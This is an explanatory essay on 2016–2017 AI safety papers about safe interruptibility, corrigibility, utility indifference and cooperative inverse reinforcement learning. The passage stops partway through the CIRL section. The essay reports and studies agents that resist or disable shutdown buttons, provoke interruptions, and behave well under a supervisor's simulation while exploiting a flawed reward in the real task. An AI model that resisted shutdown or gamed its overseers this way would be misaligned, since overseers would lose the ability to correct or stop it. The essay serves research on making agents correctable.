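# How the AI Safety Papers of 2016–2017 Presented Long-Term Concerns to Conference Reviewers

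## The four papers, the concerns behind them and the terms they use

AI safety research studies how to build artificial agents that do what people intend and that people can still correct when something goes wrong. For years, the most forward-looking part of this research appeared mostly in books, essays and small workshops. In 2016 and 2017, four papers that grew out of it passed peer review at major AI conferences. The long-term concern behind them was that very capable future AI systems could pursue wrong goals or resist human correction. Each paper restated part of this concern in a formalism, an established mathematical framework in which researchers can state a problem and then prove or measure something about it.

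Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, wrote the earliest of the four papers, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). It defines conditions under which human interruptions do not distort what an agent learns, and proves that some standard learning algorithms meet them or can do so after a simple change. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) accepted the paper on 6 May 2016, according to Oxford's record, and met in Jersey City that June.

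Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, all at Berkeley, wrote two of the papers. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* formally defines value alignment, which means making a machine's objective serve what the humans concerned want. Its model, CIRL, is a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The paper appeared at NIPS (now NeurIPS) in Barcelona in December 2016. *The Off-Switch Game* was published by the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2017. It shows that a robot unsure of what a human wants can have a reason to leave its off switch working.

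The last of the four papers, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, was a joint effort of OpenAI and DeepMind for NIPS 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips showed the better behaviour, so nobody had to write a reward function.

### Two informal arguments

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, liked to use a chess-playing robot to argue that AI systems would resist being shut down. His *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings in February 2008, holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. One of these is self-protection. Omohundro (2009) explained in *AGI-08 Talk* that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so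 any action that lets someone turn it off rates very low by the robot's own scoring, and a robot capable enough to work this out will act to prevent it. Even a robot that places no value on its own existence has reason to protect itself, because it must keep running to play chess.

Many people did not accept that a machine would try to preserve itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up "red in the face" to object. The incentive comes from the machine's goal, so nobody has to program self-preservation into it, as a common objection assumed. The assumption that the system chooses its actions by their expected effect on a fixed goal is more open to question. Omohundro defended it with an argument from economics. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent maximises expected utility when it picks the action with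 the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. An agent that does not behave this way can be exploited. For example, if it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, it will travel in circles and waste its resources. Omohundro thought a self-improving system would find and remove such weaknesses in itself. The argument does not settle whether the systems people actually train come anywhere near maximising expected utility.

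The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out two theses. The "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that agents with very different final goals would share many of the same sub-goals. The second became widely known through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a summary of the book published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a sub-goal counts as one of these if it raises the chance of success across a wide range of goals and environments. Self-preservation is first on the summary's list, followed by keeping one's goals unchanged.

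The worry about wrong objectives is older, and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave it a classic statement in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) compares machines to the magic of folk tales, which grants a wish exactly as worded. In one such tale, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after machinery kills his son. Wiener also describes a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He concluded that when people cannot step in, they had better make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In the article, people cannot step in because the machine works so fast that it finishes before they have the information to stop it, not because it resists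 them.

The two arguments are much more worrying together. A wrong objective is an ordinary bug as long as somebody notices in time and can switch the machine off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes how the two problems combine. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. By default, it has reason to stop them from replacing U with U*, because the change scores badly according to U. Understanding better what the programmers meant does not help, since the agent still maximises U.

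### Utility indifference and corrigibility

Armstrong had already tried to remove the incentive by adjusting the agent's values. In the scenario of Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI would simply secure the explosives first. Armstrong's remedy ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and changes the utility of every world in which the explosion happens:

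new utility = old utility − U(explosion) + U(no explosion)

The two U terms are the average utilities the AI expects in each case, given the same history up to that moment. If it expects 10 when it survives and 2 when it does not, 8 is added to the utility of every world in which the explosion happens. The expected utility is then 10 in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by making the explosion less likely. This can be done without understanding the rest of the AI's utility function.

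Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applied indifference to an off button and then to changes of goal, where a compensating term offsets whatever the agent would lose by the switch. This approach has the advantage of leaving the agent's beliefs unchanged. The obvious alternative, convincing the AI that nobody will ever press the button, would give a powerful reasoner a false belief, with unpredictable results. Armstrong also noted that an indifferent AI has no reason to look after the button and may dismantle it for raw materials.

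*Corrigibility* asked for more than indifference. Three of its authors, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Armstrong was the fourth. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least to report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or modifies itself. As a miniature of the whole problem they took a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The task is to combine a normal utility function, which may be flawed, with one that rewards shutting down, so that the result

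1. makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button,
2. gives it no incentive to prevent the press,
3. gives it no incentive to cause the press,
4. makes it build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too, and
5. otherwise leaves it pursuing the normal utility function.

Switching from one function to the other when the button is pressed does not work. If shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it will give up some utility to prevent the press. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent may misbehave on purpose to alarm the programmers into pressing. A version of Armstrong's correction removes both incentives, and an agent with it does shut down on command, but Soares and colleagues proved that it fails in other ways. Such an agent will not give up even the smallest amount of utility to make sure that machinery it programs also obeys the button. It also acts as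 if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5, but it values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because it considers only the cases where the button stays up, and in all of those the coin has landed heads.

The paper left the problem "wide-open". It also described making the agent uncertain about its own utility function as unlikely to lead to a general understanding of corrigibility, though both Berkeley papers soon built on that kind of uncertainty. In 2026, *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, described the literature as still lacking goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives, and offered a construction meant to supply them.

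### The basic terms, with a warehouse robot

The work on indifference and corrigibility deals with idealised agents that have complete utility functions. The four conference papers use the vocabulary of game theory and reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A small example, slightly simplified from Orseau and Armstrong, introduces most of this vocabulary.

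The agent is a robot that works in a warehouse. At each step indoors, it can sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or go outside for a reward of 0. Once outside, it can carry boxes for a reward of 1 per step. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers, and it defines the task. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, such as "always sort" or "go out and keep carrying".

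To compare policies, the agent needs a way to weigh early rewards against late ones. Discounting multiplies each successive reward by another factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6, while going out and carrying forever is worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the robot should go out. With γ = 0.5, later rewards count for less and the totals are 1.2 and 1, so the robot should stay in, even though the rewards themselves haven't changed.

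If the robot can see everything that matters about its situation, and what happens next depends only on that situation and its action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. If rain makes carrying impossible and the robot cannot see the weather from indoors, part of the state is hidden, and the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The robot then has to act on a belief, such as a probability of one half that it is raining, and revise it when it hears drops on the roof.

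A robot that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions that look bad to find out whether they are. It might go outside and then, as a random experiment, turn back empty-handed. Its current estimates of the value of each action once outside are 10 for carrying and 5.4 for turning back. An on-policy method learns the value of the behaviour the robot actually follows, including experiments. Sarsa, the standard example, would therefore move the estimate for going outside towards 0.9 × 5.4, or about 4.9, which is less than the 6 the robot gets from sorting. An off-policy method learns the value of some other behaviour, usually the best one. Q-learning, the best-known example, would use the estimate for carrying instead and move the estimate for going outside towards 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under standard conditions, and if the experiments fade out slowly enough, both methods reach the best policy.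 The difference matters for shutdown because a human who interrupts a robot also makes it do something it would not have chosen.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction, inferring reward from behaviour. For example, the robot might already know that sorting is worth 0.6 to a human worker, and see the worker go out and carry boxes all day. If the worker is choosing optimally with γ = 0.9, carrying must be worth at least two thirds per step, but it could be worth 1 or 50. Observed behaviour usually fits many reward functions, and the inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the person was acting optimally.

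Once the human can respond to the robot, the situation is a game in the technical sense that each player's payoff depends on what both do. If a warehouse manager and a robot are both scored on how much the manager benefits, they are playing a cooperative game with identical payoffs. If only the manager knows whether carrying matters more than sorting, that knowledge is private information, and the robot can treat the manager's actions as evidence of which matters more. A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most when the other player's policy is fixed.

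### From the workshop to the main track

Armstrong's 2015 paper and *Corrigibility* were both part of a workshop on AI and ethics at the AAAI conference in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. MIRI had announced the acceptance of *Corrigibility* the previous October, in *New paper* (2014). A workshop is a small meeting attached to a big conference. Its organisers choose the theme and usually find reviewers who already take an interest in it. Review tends to be lighter, and the papers stay out of the conference's main proceedings. In the main track, several reviewers from across the field assess each submission. The conference rejects most submissions and publishes the rest in its proceedings, which other researchers treat as the record of the field. The main track also has a larger audience. Almost 6,000 people attended NIPS 2016, according to Krakovna's *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (2016).

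A main-track paper has to convince different people than a workshop paper does. The organisers of a workshop on AI and ethics already agree that the subject deserves a meeting. A main-track reviewer may have no opinion about superintelligence, or may think little of the idea, but can still check whether a proof about Q-learning is correct or whether an agent has learned to play an Atari game. Stating a long-term concern in those terms lets such a reviewer judge the work, but it may also leave out parts of the concern that the formalism can't express.

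In the four papers, the authors put long-term concerns into a form that conference reviewers could check. The evidence for how much of those concerns remained in the papers starts with their formal models and experiments. It also includes the wording of their abstracts and introductions, surveys of what AI researchers thought about risk at the time, public reviews, the revisions authors made before submitting the final "camera-ready" text, and what the same people told audiences outside the conferences.

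## Interruptibility: shutdown treated as a question in reinforcement learning theory

The warehouse robot introduced above has a correct reward function, since carrying boxes matters more than sorting them and earns more reward. Orseau and Armstrong added rain to the example. When it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it receives no reward. Suppose this happens on half of the steps it spends outside. With γ = 0.9, going back out every time now yields a discounted total reward of about 3.1, down from 9 without the shutdowns, while sorting forever still yields 6. A robot that learns from this experience will stay indoors and sort, which is not the intended behavior.

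Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown because it works out what it would lose by being off. The warehouse robot doesn't need to know what a shutdown is, because it averages the rewards that follow its actions, and the average for going outside has dropped. The same process can teach an agent to attack the button. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulation in which an agent earns reward by staying on a blue cell, and an operator can press a button that makes it leave. If the operator uses the button during training, the agent eventually learns by trial and error to walk over to the button, disable it and come back. It gives up a little reward on the way and still ends with a total of 9,945, slightly below the maximum.

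Orseau and Armstrong warned that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. Armstrong's earlier remedy was to give the agent a compensating reward, but the 2016 paper used a different method.

### An interruption as a change of policy

Orseau and Armstrong left the agent's observations and rewards alone and changed its behaviour instead, which made the interruption part of the agent's policy rather than its environment. Without this change, the robot in the rainy warehouse chooses "carry" and ends up back indoors with no reward, which counts as evidence against carrying. In their version, the button temporarily overrides the robot's choice, and the robot executes "go inside" as if it had decided to. It correctly learns that going inside earns no reward, and it learns nothing about carrying.

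Formally, an interruption scheme has three parts, written ⟨I, θ, πᴵᴺᵀ⟩:

- I, the initiation function, takes the history so far and returns a number between 0 and 1 for whether to interrupt. It might return 1 when the robot is on the edge of a cliff or when an operator has sent a signal by remote control, and 0 otherwise.
- θ is a sequence of numbers θ₁, θ₂ and so on, all between 0 and 1, that limits the probability of an interruption taking effect at each step.
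- πᴵᴺᵀ, the interruption policy, is what the agent does during an interruption, such as stopping or stepping back from the cliff.

The policy that the agent follows the rest of the time is its base policy, π. Combining the two gives an interruptible policy, which takes action a after history h with probability

INTᶿ(π)(a | h) = θₜ I(h) πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h)

For example, suppose the operator has pressed the button, so I = 1, and θ is currently 0.9. If the base policy is to carry and the interruption policy is to go inside, the robot goes inside with probability 0.9 and keeps carrying with probability 0.1.

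Orseau and Armstrong stressed that θ is part of the agent and gives the probability that a press of the button, once made, takes effect. The 0.1 therefore doesn't measure how often people press it. They made the button unreliable on purpose, because if it always worked in some situation, the agent would never find out what its own choice would have led to there and might never learn the best policy. So θ starts below 1 and has to approach 1 over time.

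The probability θ that a press takes effect can approach 1 only slowly. One schedule that they proved adequate for simple learners is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, where 0 < c ≤ 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more dependable, but the agent then takes longer to learn about the situations in which people press it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) used similar schedules in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and pointed out that these schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. If the operator tried less often, θ could rise faster.

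### What counts as safe

The formula can make any policy interruptible, but whether the result is safe depends on what the agent learns while it is being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong consider it safe if the agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before.

To make this precise, let V(π, h) be the expected discounted reward from following policy π after history h, with no interruptions from then on. Let π* be the policy that maximises this value, and let hₜ be the history up to time t of an agent that follows INTᶿ(π). The base policy π is asymptotically safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence θₜ approaching 1 for which

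V(π*, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, in every environment of the class under study. In other words, if the operator put the button away at some late time t, the agent would do almost as well from there as the best possible policy. There is also a weaker version, in which only the average of the gap over time has to shrink to zero. This allows for agents that never quite stop experimenting.

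An environment with two states is enough to show how an agent can fail. Take γ = 0.5. In state s₁, action a pays 1 and leads to s₂, while action b pays 0.9 and leads back to s₁. In s₂, action a pays 1 again, but an interruption there forces the agent to take b, which pays 0. Starting from s₁, the values are:

| Behaviour | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always a, no interruptions | 1/(1 − 0.5) | 2 |
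| Always a, θ at least 0.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) | at most 1.75 |
| Always b in s₁ | 0.9/(1 − 0.5) | 1.8 |

The 1.75 is an upper limit because the calculation allows an interruption only at the second step and counts the full reward of 1 at every later step.

An agent that maximises the reward it actually collects, interruptions included, therefore always chooses b. It earns 1.8, and nobody interrupts it because it never goes where interruptions happen. By the usual standards of reinforcement learning, this policy is optimal. It still fails even the weaker version of the definition, because its reward stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum of 2. Always choosing a meets the definition, although it earns less for as long as people keep interrupting. The definition is meant to sacrifice some reward so that the agent has no reason to avoid the places where people would stop it.

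### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

If all learning ended before deployment, engineers could find the best policy without interruptions and add a shutdown button afterwards. The problem arises when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it.

Q-learning and Sarsa differ, as the warehouse example showed, in the target towards which they move an estimate. Suppose the estimates are in a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, and action a in state s has just brought reward r and led to state s′. The targets for that entry are then as follows, with Safe-Sarsa being Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa:

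- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next
- Safe-Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is an action drawn from the base policy

Suppose the agent has taken a in s₁ and arrived in s₂, where the operator interrupts and forces b. Q-learning updates its estimate for a in s₁ using the highest entry for s₂, which is the entry for a, so the forced action doesn't affect that update. The interruption also adds an observation about taking b in s₂, but the observation is accurate because b yields no reward there. Interruptions therefore change how often the agent updates each entry in the table, but not the values the entries converge to. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning satisfies the strong version of the definition for this reason. The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable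 from every other, and exploration that fades slowly enough for the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa's target for the same update uses b, because b is the action the agent took next. Once θ reaches 0.5, Sarsa's estimate for taking a in s₁ settles at 1.75 or less, and it ends up preferring b, as the reward-maximising agent did. Safe-Sarsa changes only the target. The robot still carries out the action the operator imposed, but the update uses an action the robot might have chosen for itself. The update rule is then the same as for Sarsa without interruptions, so it leads to the same values whatever θ is.

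Orseau also helped test the prediction on neural networks, in a set of small grid environments. In one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent must pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. A button on a longer route disables the interruption. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, so it scores highest by taking the detour and pressing the button. A2C, an on-policy agent, learned to do that, while Rainbow, an off-policy agent, ignored the interruptions.

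The result for Rainbow depended on a small code change. When an interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, "left", with "up", the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often fails, and the interruption would have become part of the environment again. The theorem about Q-learning holds only if the software records the action the agent actually took.

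*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later showed that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it ignores such interventions. It also showed that, under more general interventions, the values ordinary Sarsa is meant to learn may not exist.

Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether "policy-search" algorithms could also be made safe. These algorithms adjust a policy directly and keep the changes that raise the total score. When Langlois and Everitt ran one, an evolution strategy, on the off-switch task, it learned to disable the switch. This type of algorithm only compares whole policies by their total reward, so it has no step-by-step target from which a programmer could remove the effect of an interruption.

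### An ideal agent as a counter-example

Q-learning and Sarsa need small environments in which no mistake is permanent, so the proofs about them do not apply to a very capable agent acting in the real world. For that case, Orseau and Armstrong studied an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which assigns a probability to every computable environment and plans accordingly. AIXI's performance depends on the probabilities it starts with and does not always approach the best possible, so AIXI cannot meet the definition even without interruptions.

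Orseau and Armstrong used an agent that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter had designed in 2011. The agent has a numbered list of all the deterministic environments that a computer program could describe. At each step it finds the first environment on the list that fits everything it has seen and follows the best policy for that environment. Occasionally it takes a run of random actions instead. In the original design, these runs become rare so quickly that θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore more often, which allowed θ to rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and reduced the share of ignored presses to about 7%.

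The proof that this agent is weakly safely interruptible works by contradiction. The agent only moves down its list, and it cannot move past the true environment because no observation will ever contradict it. It must therefore settle permanently on one entry. Suppose the best policy for that entry kept falling short of the true optimum by some fixed margin. The entry and the true environment would then differ in a way that a particular run of τ actions would expose. Random exploration produces that run again and again despite continued interruptions, because the chance of τ steps without an interruption falls very slowly, as (1/log t)^τ. The agent would eventually find the evidence and drop the entry, contrary to the assumption. Exploration also becomes rare enough that the average reward lost to it goes to zero.

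Orseau and Armstrong presented this theorem as a counterexample to the worry, which they traced to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The theorem refutes the broadest form of the claim, that resistance follows from intelligence alone, because an agent can learn to operate in any computable deterministic environment and still have no tendency to resist shutdown.

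Omohundro's argument, however, concerned agents that choose actions by what will really happen, including being switched off. The ideal agent evaluates its options as though its own policy would always stay in control. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly describes safely interruptible algorithms as optimising a hypothetical objective that leaves out the effect of interruptions on later behaviour. When the same idea is applied to changes in an agent's reward function, the agents "sidestep" Omohundro's argument. The theorem therefore shows that designers can avoid the incentive by building an agent that assumes its policy will stay in control, which is false whenever people use the button. It does not cover an agent that takes future interruptions into account when it plans.

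The false assumption that makes an agent disregard a supervisor's interference with its actions also makes it disregard damage it does to itself, as Leike and colleagues observed in another of their grids. On the way to the goal is a bottle of whisky, which gives the agent a small reward if it drinks but makes most of its later moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the route as if it would still control its moves. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa-style update, it learned to avoid the bottle.

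### What the restatement keeps and leaves out

While the paper was still under review, Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, distinguished corrigibility, the safe change of an agent's values, from interruptibility, the safe change of its policy. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) likewise called the work an attempt to formalise "one piece" of corrigibility. The work keeps one idea from the long-term concern, that an agent should have no incentive to prevent or provoke human intervention.

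Yudkowsky, one of Armstrong's co-authors on *Corrigibility*, considered interruptibility a small part of the problem. His encyclopedia-style entry *Interruptibility*, last edited in February 2017, describes it as a subproblem of corrigibility as seen from within machine learning. It concerns systems that repeat what worked and avoid what didn't, and it keeps them from treating an interruption as a bad outcome. But the method changes only what happens after a real interruption, so an AI that reasons like Omohundro's chess robot could foresee a shutdown and act before anyone touched the button. Yudkowsky also argued that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to preserve it.

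The description fits Q-learning and Sarsa better than it fits the ideal agent, which plans ahead. That agent poses no threat to the button because it leaves interruptions out of its planning, however many it has experienced. Yudkowsky's point about the code is harder to answer. The paper keeps the interruption scheme separate from the environment, so the question of whether an agent might rewrite the scheme doesn't arise. A program running on a physical computer lacks this separation because its code is part of the world it acts on.

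The definition also gives the agent no reason to keep the button in working order, a weakness it shares with Armstrong's earlier work on indifference. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses this by giving the agent several separate utility functions in strict order of priority, one of which rewards preserving access to the switch. The term "interruptibility" is also used more broadly now. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls that let them do so. It advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop.

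The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it does not bound the agent's bias after any finite number of steps. For the simple learners, the assumption that every state can be reached from every other rules out permanent damage. For the ideal agent, permanent damage is possible, but the definition compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. An agent that breaks the button during a run of random actions can still satisfy the definition, because it is then compared with the best policy for a world where the button is broken.

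The guarantee also covers only a single learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues gave the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking, even when there is snow on the road. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not help, because Adam's interruptions override only his own car's actions and are still part of the environment for Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the requirement of optimal behaviour with a requirement that the learning process keep exploring and update its estimates in a way that does not depend on interruptions. Agents that see only their own actions can meet this requirement if they can detect interruptions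 and discard the affected experience.

The paper's largest omission is that its problem statement excludes wrong reward functions. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator "has designed a correct reward function for the task" and asked how to keep interventions from distorting what the agent learns. In Wiener's bottle factory and in *Corrigibility*, people need to intervene because the objective is wrong. If the reward function is wrong, safe interruptibility guarantees that the agent still converges on the best policy for that function, however many times people stop it.

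Langlois and Everitt built a task whose reward function had a flaw that agents could exploit. Doing the real task as intended gave a reward of 2, and exploiting the flaw gave 3. But a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in a simulation, and if the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real task, with a penalty of 3. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, and the supervisor caught it every time. The evolution strategy behaved as intended in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task, which was the policy with the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low score, because its failures made the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

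People would still have to notice the fault and correct it themselves, since the agent draws no conclusion from being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described their work on the off switch as complementary. They looked for conditions under which the best policy lets a human switch the agent off, while Orseau and Armstrong looked for conditions under which switching it off does not disturb learning. If the owner of Wiener's factory ordered a halt, the order would be the best available evidence that maximum production was the wrong goal. A safely interruptible controller would stop the machines but learn nothing about the goal, and it would start making bottles again when the interruption ended.

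## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: value alignment treated as a game

A robot can learn from an order to stop only if it is unsure of its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built CIRL, their model of value alignment, around such a robot, which has to work out from a human's behaviour which reward to maximise.

### What goes wrong when a robot only watches

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the obvious plan of letting a robot watch people, infer their reward function by IRL and then maximise it. They illustrated both flaws with examples involving coffee.

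A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they find coffee rewarding. If it adopts their reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell later told AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, that such a robot would copy a person's whole morning routine, washing its own face and then trying to drink coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal always to maximise the human's reward. Evidence about coffee then changes what the robot does for the human, and it can have a pot ready while the person is still washing.

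The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes people do a task efficiently, as if no robot were learning from them. But someone who makes a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. A good teacher would stop to explain these things. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a few bad cups under supervision. Standard IRL doesn't allow for any of this. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made a similar point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, where they noted that telling a robot you want coffee at 8 every morning is much easier than making it yourself at 8 for several days in a row.

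To deal with both flaws, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the human and the robot in a game where both receive the human's reward, so the human needs no separate incentive to teach. A person who takes a minute to show the robot the coffee supplies loses a little reward now but gains more later from better coffee. An earlier model, the "hidden-goal MDP", also had a machine help someone whose goal it could not observe, but it treated the human as part of the environment and so left out the human's reasons to teach.

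### The game

Formally, a CIRL game is an MDP with two players who receive identical payoffs:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states, which both players can see.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human takes action aᴴ and the robot takes action aᴿ.
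- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, and it never changes.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities, which give the robot its prior, meaning its belief about θ before it has seen the human do anything.
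- γ is the discount factor.

The game starts with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. At each step, both players see the state and choose actions, then receive the same reward and see each other's actions. In the warehouse, θ could be how much the manager values a carried box.

Because the payoffs are identical, the pair of policies with the highest expected discounted reward is best for both players. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguished finding this pair from solving the game in practice. The pair represents the best that a human and a robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ.

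### Why the robot's belief is enough

Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have observed. The running time of general algorithms grows doubly exponentially. CIRL games are easier because the human's only private information is θ, which the human learns before the first move.

The proof relies on an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a decision rule, which lists one action for every possible value of θ. The human takes the action listed for the true θ. The coordinator sees this action and uses the list to update the probabilities of the different values of θ. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. Because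 the coordinator is a single decision-maker who cannot see θ, the game has become a POMDP. It has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and θ.

Smallwood and Sondik had shown in 1973 that a decision-maker in a POMDP can act optimally on its current belief, without remembering the history that led to it. The robot sees the same things as the coordinator and can therefore hold the same belief, b, which assigns a probability to every θ. It follows that some optimal pair of policies has this form:

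- robot: (s, b) → aᴿ
- human: (s, b, θ) → aᴴ

The human's policy also depends on b, because the best lesson depends on what the robot already believes. After each human action, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, b, θ)

The last factor is the probability that the human would take this action if θ were the true value. It depends on the human's policy, so the robot can draw different conclusions from the same action depending on how it thinks the human chooses.

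These games can still be very hard to solve. At every step, the coordinator has to choose among |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| decision rules for the human, as well as among the robot's actions. With three actions for each player and ten values of θ, that makes 3¹⁰ × 3 = 177,147 options. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) shows how to avoid most of this search. Given a plan for the robot, a human who knows θ can work out their own best action, so the algorithm only has to search over the robot's actions. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the time to find an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory.

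### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a game about office supplies to show that an efficient demonstration can teach a robot poorly. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves first, making two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

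Suppose first that the human ignores the robot and maximises the immediate reward, as IRL assumes. The human then makes two staples if θ is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that will get no more evidence, as here, should act as if θ were the average of its belief, which is 0.25 in this case. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.

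If θ is really 0.49, this is a mistake, because the human likes the two products almost equally. With no discounting, the human's options are:

| Human makes | Reward now | Robot then makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 | 90 staples | 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1 | 50 of each | 50 × 1 = 50 | 51 |

Making one of each costs the human 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later.

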